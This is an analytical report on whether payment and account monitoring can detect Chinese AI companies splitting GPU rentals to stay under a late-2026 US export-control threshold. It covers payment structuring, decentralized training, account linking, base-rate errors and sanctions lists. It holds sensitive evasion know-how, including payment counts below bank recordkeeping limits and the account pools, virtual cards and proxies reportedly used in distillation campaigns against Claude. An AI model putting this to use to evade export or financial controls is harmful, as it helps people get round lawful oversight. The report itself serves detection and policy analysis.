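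The more payments a buyer makes, the more chances they have to make a mistake. Suppose a buyer makes thirty payments, and each independently has a 2% chance of leading to an exchange account in the buyer's name. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If an analyst has already linked the payments to each other, that one payment is enough to connect the buyer to the whole rental.

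A card issuer can link every charge to a name from the start because someone must pass an identity check to get a new card, though that person may be an employee or a broker. Creating a crypto wallet requires no such check, and a buyer whose money never passes through an exchange that knows his identity may stay anonymous. Splitting the $86,400 into small payments adds little to that anonymity.

Whether card or cryptocurrency payments are easier to trace also depends on who is tracing them. Researchers and journalists can study a public ledger but can't demand card records. A US investigator with legal authority would often find the card payments easier to trace, if the marketplace or its payment processor keeps all thirty charges under one customer account.

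## How much useful computing small payments can buy

Thirty payments of $2,880 buy 34,560 GPU-hours on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour each. That is somewhat less computing than it took to train INTELLECT-1, a small language model from 2024, and roughly a ten-thousandth of what goes into the largest models. How much small payments matter depends on how many a project needs and whether the chips they pay for can work together.

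### Reaching the license threshold

The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s. Renting that many for thirty days at $2.50 per GPU-hour costs about $1.4 million. US banks must keep details of transfers of $3,000 or more. A customer who kept every payment below that amount would need at least 455 payments, about fifteen a day.

Nvidia's newer B200 runs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so only 333 of them are needed to reach the threshold. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour. At that price, renting 333 of them for thirty days costs about $880,000, or 295 payments. A B200 costs more per hour than an H100, but it is so much faster that reaching the threshold costs about a third less.

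The thirty days are an assumption, since the rule states no minimum rental period. Renting 758 H100s for one hour costs $1,895, so a customer could reach the threshold with one payment of under $3,000, though an hour on those chips is far too little to train a modern language model from scratch.

### Paying for a training run

Developers measure a training run by the total number of operations it takes. The chip time follows from a simple formula:

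GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. At that rate an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours and costs about $1.8 million at $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes a hundred times as many H100-hours and costs about $176 million.

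Paying for the smaller run in amounts under $3,000 would take at least 586 payments, and the larger run would take about 58,500. If each run lasted ninety days, a monitor would see six or seven payments a day for the smaller run and 650 a day for the larger one.

By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 758 H100s, just below the license threshold, finishes 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶. A cluster of 333 B200s would take the same time, since TPP rises in proportion to speed. Someone who stays just below the threshold in one data center can therefore train a respectable mid-sized model, but nothing close to the largest ones.

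### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The $2.50 figure is illustrative and a little low. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price across 36 listings was higher, at $3.53.

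The gap between the two is unsurprising, as large customers negotiate. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand list prices on October 1, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. On Akash, an H100 cost $2.73. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article on Akash's own website, puts prices across the market at about $2 to $12, with the most expensive eight-GPU servers from the largest cloud companies at $12.29 per chip.

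The table repeats the earlier calculations at several of these prices. Each payment count is the smallest number of payments under $3,000 that would cover the bill.

| Purchase | H100 at $2.50 | H100 at $2.74 | H100 at $4.50 | B200 at $3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold hardware for thirty days | $1.36 million, 455 payments | $1.50 million, 499 payments | $2.46 million, 819 payments | $0.88 million, 295 payments |
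| 10²⁴ operations | $1.76 million, 586 payments | $1.92 million, 642 payments | $3.16 million, 1,054 payments | $1.14 million, 379 payments |
| 10²⁶ operations | $176 million, 58,500 payments | $192 million, 64,100 payments | $316 million, 105,000 payments | $114 million, 37,900 payments |

The choice of chip and seller changes the result by a factor of almost three. Across that range, a run of 10²⁴ operations still takes hundreds of small payments, or at most about a thousand, and a run of 10²⁶ takes tens of thousands.

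The spread in prices is a bigger problem for a monitor trying to estimate from payments how many GPUs a customer is renting. A customer who spends $1.5 million in a month might be renting about 1,040 H100s at $2 an hour each, well over the license threshold, or about 170 at $12.29, far below it.

Prices also change, so a bank that based a monitoring rule on a fixed dollar amount would have to keep revising it. SemiAnalysis' composite of advertised and contract prices for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so a dollar bought more than twice as much computing. Contract prices, however, rose from $1.45–2.00 in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the last weeks of November.

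### Why one cluster means one seller

In each step of ordinary training, groups of chips take different batches of text and calculate how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The groups then pool these proposed changes, called gradients, and each applies the same update to its copy of the model. The next step can't begin until this is done. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips within a group also have to pass intermediate results to each other during each step.

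This requires extremely fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual requirement as delays of a few millionths of a second and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second between machines. Nobody can assemble such a cluster at short notice from whatever is available, so a developer has to build one or rent one from an operator that has.

One slow or broken chip can also hold up all the others in a training run, which is why Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

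The chips for a run of 10²⁴ operations have to sit on one network, which helps anyone tracing the payments. Suppose a buyer splits the bill into 642 payments from dozens of cards, companies and wallets. No single bank may see more than a few thousand dollars, but the network's operator receives the full $1.9 million, minus any reseller's margin. If several resellers stand between the buyer and the operator, the operator may know only the resellers' names. It would still know that machines booked through different resellers were constantly exchanging data, because it would have had to set up the network to allow this.

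Operators that rent out large blocks of chips concentrate the payments even earlier by asking for a deposit. SemiAnalysis' prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% upfront. For 758 H100s over three months at $2.74 an hour, that deposit would be about $1.1 million. An operator could agree to take it in hundreds of payments, but would surely question the request. Renting on demand avoids the deposit, but the operator must have spare chips, and SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

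A seller that receives all the money may not know that it comes from one buyer, particularly if the buyer has opened many accounts. But it is the only company with both the payment records and the usage logs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar point about AI governance in general, that regulators are drawn to large data centers because these are easy to detect and only a few companies own them. This argument holds as long as training needs a single cluster.

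### Training over slow connections

Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that training a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, over such connections with ordinary methods would take around 5,000 years. Each update would take about eight days to send, and the run needs about 235,000 updates.

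Researchers have therefore looked for ways to communicate less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of "inner steps", without contacting the others.
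3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarizes everything it has learned in that round.
4. The sites exchange these differences, average them and use the average to update the shared model. This is the "outer step".
5. Everyone starts the next round from the updated model.

With 500 inner steps per round, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and the researchers found only a small loss in quality. But the copies drift apart between outer steps, and the more sites there are, the less useful the average becomes. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that a run would need six times as many operations as a centralized one, though extrapolating that far from eight sites makes the estimate uncertain.

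Later methods also shrink the messages. SparseLoCo, which the largest internet run used, divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The site keeps track of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so most of the information arrives eventually.

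Another successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so the processors spend much less time waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such runs survive failures. Google works on these methods, and according to Epoch AI, large companies study distributed training partly to tolerate broken hardware and keep older chips in use.

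A different approach splits the model across machines. In Agora, a system by Avraham and colleagues, each machine holds only one of the model's seven consecutive stages, so consumer GPUs can take part. Each batch of text passes from machine to machine over the internet, and the system compresses the data sent between stages about a hundredfold.

### The largest runs over the internet

Four public runs show how far these methods had come by late 2026. Most of the figures come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), and those for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues. The operation counts use the standard estimate of six per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The last column gives the cost of renting an ordinary H100 cluster for the same number of operations, at 40% utilization and $2.74 an hour.

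| Run | Parameters and training text | Chips | Operations | Reported efficiency | Equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% of time spent computing | $115,000 |
| Consilience | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion tokens | Unknown | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | $550,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 contributors at a time, usually with 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% of time spent computing | $910,000 |
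| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of an H100 cluster's output for the same computing power | $50,000 |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's 94.5% is the share of each round that contributors spent training, since they trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds. It doesn't measure how close the chips came to their peak speed during training. Pluralis' 63% is a more demanding measure, comparing how much text its pool processed per unit of computing power with how much a centralized cluster did. Pluralis reached that figure with consumer hardware that kept joining and leaving the pool, counting 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days.

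Covenant-72B is the more important run for the question of scale. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had centralized training on nearly twice as much text. It did a little worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result puts training over the internet about level with the centralized training of three years earlier.

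All four runs are inexpensive. The largest would have cost less than $1 million in rent, or about 305 payments of under $3,000. That run was also small by the export rule's standard. Twenty contributors with eight B200s each have an aggregate TPP of about 5.8 million, less than half the threshold, even if BIS counted all their machines as one linked data center.

At least 70 contributors took part in the Covenant-72B run over its course, each using their own chips or renting them, so no single seller collected all the rent. The project rewarded them through a blockchain called Bittensor. A contributor who rented eight B200s at $3.68 an hour each would have paid a cloud company about $21,000 a month, and that company would have had no need to know what the other contributors were doing.

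A monitor could still have found the project by means other than its payments. Covenant's contributors exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a US company, and a validator decided whose updates to use in each round. In the Pluralis run, a central service admitted every machine and assigned it a stage of the model. Decentralized training still needs a coordinator, which may be easier to find than the payments.

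These projects were easy to study because they were open. A company that wanted to keep its model private would find this kind of training harder. With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so the company would have to trust the owner of every machine. Agora avoids this by splitting the model, but so far only at 8.6 billion parameters.

### How far behind the frontier

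In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $960 million in rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour, which would take about 320,000 payments of just under $3,000.

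Epoch AI thinks the methods could go much further, and that the harder part is collecting enough chips. Internet training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. At those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the growth would last. It compared these projects with Folding@home, a volunteer network for protein research whose members' computers, at their peak, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days. It also considered the Bitcoin network, which has roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI chips would be enough to build a data center for a frontier model. Epoch AI concluded that internet projects are unlikely to reach the frontier before 2030.

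The two runs from 2026, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, fit this cautious view because neither exceeded the range Epoch AI had given the year before. If the largest models kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and decentralized runs has widened. The decentralized marketplaces aren't large enough to close it either. Even if all 334 of Akash's GPUs in early 2026 had been H100s working together at 40% utilization, they would have needed about three months for 10²⁴ operations and about 24 years for 10²⁶.

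A few medium-sized clusters could also train one model together, a middle option between a single cluster and hundreds of volunteers. The largest AI companies are already moving in this direction with their own data centers. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects companies to enlarge single data centers first. When one company owns all the sites, the rent still goes to one seller, and the export rule's provision on linked data centers was written with such networks in mind.

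A renter could in principle do the same with clusters from different sellers. With eight sites, the efficiency lost by using DiLoCo would raise the cost of a run of 10²⁴ operations from $1.9 million to about $2.9 million, or about $360,000 for each seller. Contracts of that size are much harder to recognize than one large contract. But each seller would still have a customer running more than a hundred H100s around the clock for weeks, so the arrangement would not resemble a crowd of anonymous hobbyists. No public report describes a Chinese company training a model this way, and the known large leases suggest that the companies with the most money haven't needed to.

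### Work that splits easily

Large-scale pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, is the hardest work to split across scattered machines. Much of the other work AI companies do with their chips is easier to split up.

Inference, or running a finished model, is the simplest case. One user's answer doesn't depend on another's, so twenty servers in twenty countries can do nearly as much as twenty in one building, provided the model fits on a single server, as a 72-billion-parameter model does. A customer can rent each server by the day from a different company, without needing a fast connection between them.

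The same goes for generating training data, in which one model writes text that another will learn from. A payment of $3,000 buys about 1,095 H100-hours at $2.74 each. Chips generate text at well below their peak speed, but even at 10% of peak, those hours are enough for a 72-billion-parameter model to write roughly 2.7 billion tokens. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has run a decentralized project of this kind, SYNTHETIC-2.

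Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, can be partly divided among distant machines. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the best ones more likely. Generating attempts takes most of the computing, and distant machines can do it because the attempts may come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. More than 800 machines took part in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, which aimed to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts used four times as much computing as training, so about four-fifths of the work could be spread across distant machines. The company trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, which suggests that a single cluster is still more convenient when a developer can get one.

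Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often costs so little that a buyer would barely need to split the payment. Covenant AI turned its 72-billion-parameter model into a chatbot by training it on 14.8 billion tokens, which took about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations. One server with eight B200 GPUs could do that in about ten days for roughly $7,300. That could be paid in three amounts under $3,000, which no bank or cloud company could distinguish from an ordinary software firm's payments.

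However, fine-tuning and the other three all require an existing model. A company that has trained one on a large leased cluster, or downloaded one for free, can do much of the remaining work with small rentals. Payment monitoring is therefore most likely to detect the pretraining run, which is expensive and usually uses computing from one seller, and least likely to detect what a company does with the model afterward.

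Some of this later work doesn't require the customer to rent a GPU. AI companies also sell access to their models by the token, and Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Businesses used more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply. Buying a few billion tokens of text from a model company may now be cheaper than renting GPUs to generate them, and the bill for those tokens doesn't list chips or GPU-hours.

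## Linking one buyer's many accounts

Suppose the invented company in Shenzhen rents its 64 H100s through sixteen accounts at one cloud provider, each with four chips and its own card. Each account is charged $240 a day, so the bank that issued its card sees what looks like a small startup's bill. The provider receives the payments from all sixteen accounts, about $115,200 over thirty days, and can compare the accounts on much more than payment amounts.

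### What a provider can compare

A bank's monitoring rules mostly use payment data. A cloud provider also has the details customers entered at signup and logs of what they did afterward.

| Record | What could link two accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Same phone number, or email addresses that follow a pattern | An agency sets up accounts for its clients |
| Payment instrument | Same card, billing address or wallet | One finance department pays for several teams |
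| Network address | Logins from the same IP address | A shared office, university or privacy service |
| Timing | Accounts opened minutes apart, machines that start and stop together | A class assignment |
| Chip type and job size | Same unusual order | A discount on that configuration |
| Software behavior | Same software package, constant traffic between machines | Popular free software, a joint project |

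Providers differ in how much of this information they collect. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required US companies to collect a minimum set of it, including payment details and IP addresses.

A provider can measure how hard chips are working and how much data moves between machines without opening the customer's files. If H100s in sixteen accounts exchange large amounts of data every few seconds, they are almost certainly training one model, whatever names are on the accounts. This traffic is more convincing evidence of a link than any payment match. But if each account runs a finished model on a separate server, the servers don't need to exchange data, so the provider would have to rely on weaker evidence to link the accounts.

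On a decentralized marketplace such as Akash, several parties hold the records that could link a buyer's accounts. The website's operator has the card and login records, and each GPU owner can see incoming connections to their machines. The hardware and hours of each order are public, so an outsider can look for similar orders across many owners. Outsiders can't do this with an ordinary cloud company.

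### From shared features to a cluster

To find clusters, an analyst can treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share an identifying detail. Suppose accounts 1 and 2 share a card, 2 and 3 share a login address, and 3 and 4 share a phone number. All four then belong to one cluster, even though 1 and 4 share none of these details. Once all sixteen accounts are in the cluster, the provider can add up the TPP of their chips, which comes to about one million.

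A match between two accounts is stronger evidence of a common buyer when it rarely occurs by chance. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. If unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some detail, relying on that detail alone will wrongly link about 500,000 pairs. Requiring two independent matches of that kind brings the expected number of wrong links below one. A shared card number should therefore be treated as strong evidence, and a shared address at a large Singapore office building as very weak evidence.

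Mistakes also spread. As with cryptocurrency wallets, one wrong link can merge two large clusters that have nothing to do with each other.

### Chinese labs' accounts at Anthropic

The best-documented recent case concerns access to AI models rather than chips. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through these accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs went through proxy services that resell it.

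Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link the DeepSeek accounts to one another. The accounts also had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, and the combination suggested to Anthropic that they were dividing up one workload. This evidence did not show who was behind the accounts. Anthropic traced them to specific DeepSeek researchers using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic's list of general grounds for naming the three labs includes IP addresses, metadata, infrastructure and corroboration from other companies, but not payments.

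Later accounts were harder to link by payment. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, connections routed through home internet addresses, and virtual cards. A virtual card is an extra card number linked to an ordinary account, so many numbers can draw on the same money. The issuer knows which numbers share an account, but a merchant sees only different numbers. Proxy services also used stolen cards and stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude, so the payment trail in those cases leads to the victim.

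Activity per account varied widely. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts tied to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 850 each. Over ten days, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A daily usage limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's looked like those of occasional users.

A cluster of accounts can also serve several buyers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, Anthropic found a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If these had been GPU accounts, adding up the chips in the cluster would have overstated how many any one company was renting.

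Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it doesn't say how many honest accounts it linked by mistake. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave it some support in September 2026 with an advisory on distillation that accuses six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But the advisory's section on attribution describes what the companies copied, not how investigators tied particular accounts to them.

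A GPU provider could link accounts the way Anthropic linked DeepSeek's, since it also sees payment methods and timing. It would have more trouble naming the buyer, because Anthropic receives the text of every request, while a GPU customer runs its own software and the provider normally doesn't read the data.

Splitting is also much easier in distillation because each exchange with Claude stands alone. The same is true of running a finished model on scattered servers, so someone could plausibly rent GPUs for that through a pool of 5,000 accounts. Pretraining usually needs a single cluster, so it is unlikely to be split this way. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese labs, so tracing accounts to one was enough to show a violation. A GPU provider that traced sixteen accounts to the Shenzhen company would have found a rental of about a twelfth of the export threshold, which may be lawful.

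### Free computing on false and stolen cards

Cloud companies have longer experience with people who open many accounts to avoid paying. In a campaign called PurpleUrchin, a group based in South Africa opened more than 130,000 accounts across cloud platforms and used them to mine cryptocurrency. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports 100,723 accounts on the web-application host Heroku alone. At its peak in November 2022, the group created three to five accounts a minute on the software-development site GitHub.

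The group mainly used free trials. For some accounts, it gave false or possibly stolen card details, used more computing than the trial allowed and left the bill unpaid. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, but it suspected others were much larger.

Another security company, Sysdig, had earlier reported finding more than 30 of the campaign's accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a similar service, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*. Unit 42 later counted fifty times as many at Heroku. The group may have opened some of those accounts in the meantime, but a gap that large is a reason to doubt that the first cluster an investigator finds is the whole operation.

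Unit 42 found the accounts by collecting more than 250 gigabytes of the group's own software packages and logs, not by following payments. This material covered several platforms, whereas Heroku and GitHub could each search only their own records.

The case is a warning to GPU providers that a card on file proves little about who the customer is. Many platforms had begun requiring a valid card to stop free-trial abuse, but the group still gained access.

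The comparison fails because the group didn't pay for its computing. The mining would have lost money if it had, according to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*. Sysdig estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, which would rent an H100 for six hours. At that rate, the Shenzhen company would need 7,680 free accounts to get $115,200 worth of computing, and free accounts don't normally include H100s. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes the fraud closest to AI work. Miners signed up for free online courses that came with access to Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models, and the provider again bore the cost.

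Nonpayment also exposes fraudsters. When a cardholder disputes a charge or a bill goes unpaid, the provider has a confirmed bad account and can look for others like it. A Chinese company that rents under a subsidiary's name and pays on time gives the provider no such starting point. Software trained to recognize stolen cards may be little help against customers whose cards are genuine.

### Why most flags would be wrong

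Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to covered buyers, the companies whose rentals count under the November 2026 rule. A test flags 90% of the covered buyers and 1% of everyone else. Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are right:

share right = (100 × 0.90) ÷ (100 × 0.90 + 999,900 × 0.01) = 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in 100 flags is correct, even though the test sounds accurate, because other accounts outnumber the covered buyers by about 10,000 to one. At twenty minutes per flagged account, the time BIS assumed in 2024 for an identity check, reviewing them all would take nearly 3,400 hours.

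A second signal with the same error rates helps much more if it is independent of the first. Requiring both would flag 81 covered buyers and about 100 others, so 45% of flags would be right. But independent signals are hard to find. Someone who uses a disposable email address for privacy is also more likely to hide his IP address. If half the innocent customers who trip the first signal also trip the second, about 5,000 of them would be flagged, and only 1.6% of flags would be right.

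The provider could also ignore small accounts. Suppose 2,000 accounts rent at least 64 H100s, and 60 of the 100 covered buyers are among them. A single signal would then flag 54 covered buyers and about 19 others.

| What the provider tests | Covered buyers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one signal | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All accounts, two independent signals | 81 | 100 | 45% |
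| All accounts, two overlapping signals | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 large accounts, one signal | 54 | 19 | 74% |
| 2,000 large accounts, two independent signals | 49 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Because of the size limit, 40 covered buyers are never tested. Some may be small customers of no interest to BIS, but others may have split a large order. The Shenzhen company's sixteen accounts, with four chips each, would all fall below the limit. A provider would catch them if it linked accounts first and applied the limit to each linked group, but it might then mistake a university's many separate researchers for one large customer.

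A provider hardly needs a statistical test for its largest customers. One employee, spending an hour on each, could ask 2,000 customers who owns them in about a year. Far fewer customers rent the 758 H100s needed to reach the export threshold, and many of them negotiate with a salesperson who can ask.

These inputs are all invented, and real ones may be worse. No one appears to have published the number of covered buyers at any cloud company or the error rates of such a test on GPU accounts. With ten covered buyers instead of 100, the share of correct flags in the first row falls to 0.09%. Even a correctly flagged buyer may be renting too little for the rule to matter.

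### Accounts at different companies

If the Shenzhen company opens its sixteen accounts at sixteen providers, each provider sees one customer with four H100s and has no related accounts to compare it with. To link the accounts, the providers would have to pool their records, which may not match even when the buyer is careless. One provider may store a card number while another has only its payment processor's substitute code. The buyer can also give each provider a different email address.

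Matching IP addresses can also mislead, because two providers that see the same address may have found a shared intermediary rather than a shared customer. Lawfare reports that many hackers linked to China hide behind covert networks of other people's devices, and that several groups may use the same network.

Existing information sharing concerns AI models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic confirm some of its findings.

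In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to a summary by Fudan University, it calls on companies and the government to share more information and coordinate their defenses. In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their activity so that no single provider can detect it. The agencies recommend correlating records across model companies, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, a signal that would work for GPU rentals too.

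No similar arrangement appears to exist for GPU rentals. BIS's 2024 proposal would have rewarded providers for joining a data-sharing consortium, but BIS never finalized it. Unlike cloud companies, US banks and other financial institutions that notify FinCEN may share information about suspected money laundering with each other under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

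Even perfect matching of accounts between providers would have limited value under the November rule, which doesn't add up a company's rentals at unconnected data centers. Matching would be more useful for discovering that a developer was training one model across several sites, or that it had given providers conflicting information about its owners.

### Privacy and competition

The base rate makes the privacy problem worse. If the provider in the example shared all 10,089 flags from its single test, 9,999 innocent customers would fall under suspicion and might lose service at several companies at once. Supporters of sharing can reply that providers need to exchange only confirmed cases, or bare indicators such as a stolen card's number, and that each recipient should investigate before acting. That would reduce the harm, though a busy compliance department may well treat another company's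 warning as proof.

Investigators can also learn a lot about people who are not suspects. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Its report describes what several of those customers were doing, including engineers who thought they were using DeepSeek to build a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A GPU provider can avoid much of this intrusion by comparing billing records without inspecting the contents of the machines.

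US law restricts cloud providers more when they share customer records with the government than when they share them with another company. The Stored Communications Act, which USCBC cited against BIS's proposed training reports, lets a provider give private parties records that don't include the contents of communications. Contracts and foreign privacy laws may still forbid such sharing.

Egan and Heim suggested a matching method called private set intersection to keep other customers' identities hidden. It normally needs exact matches, so a buyer who used a different card at each provider would escape detection. A dishonest participant could also submit guesses and learn which ones match a rival's customers.

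Competition lawyers worry partly because rival providers that know each other's customers and volumes could divide up the market or keep prices high. A joint decision to refuse a customer could also be an illegal boycott. The usual answer is to leave out commercial details and let each company make its own decisions, but nobody can add up a buyer's chips without knowing how many each provider rented to it. A neutral body could collect the volumes and tell the providers only whether the total exceeds a limit. This would keep the figures from competitors but would put them all in one place.

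Some Chinese critics see the accusations as anticompetitive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's progress. Tian is hardly neutral, and in September Anthropic accused SenseTime too. His argument doesn't address the evidence about the accounts, but an AI company that also rents out GPUs does have a conflict of interest. It would gain if other providers acted on its own analysts' judgment that a cluster of accounts belonged to a competitor.

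## Blocking a payment or cutting off a seller

A bank may have no duty to block a payment for GPUs even if it recognizes that a Chinese AI company is behind it. The duty depends partly on whether the company is on a US government list, and two of those lists are easy to confuse.

### The Entity List and the sanctions list

BIS's Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a company. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a separate list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which restricts a company's money and property.

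Suppose iFlytek, which is on the Entity List, sends $20,000 to a cloud company through a New York bank. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* explains that a BIS listing does not by itself prohibit banking services, so the bank may process the payment. If the payer were an SDN, or a company at least 50% owned by SDNs, the bank would have to hold the money in a blocked account rather than return it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

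No leading Chinese AI company appears to be on the SDN list, though several are on the Entity List.

| Company | Entity List | SDN list |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek, SenseTime | Since 2019 | No |
| Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models | Since January 2025 | No |
| Alibaba | One Singapore subsidiary, since November 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek | Approved for listing but not added as of June 2026 | No |
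| Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax | Apparently not | No |

DeepSeek has stayed off the US Entity List partly for diplomatic reasons. An interagency panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

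Alibaba is also on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The listing bars it from US defense contracts, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026), but doesn't require banks to block its payments.

Treasury could stop most of Tencent's dollar payments by adding it to the SDN list. But US banks would then also have to block the property of Riot Games, a Los Angeles video game company that Tencent owns. An administration that hesitated to put DeepSeek on the milder list seems unlikely to sanction Tencent over rented chips.

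### When financing a violation is a violation

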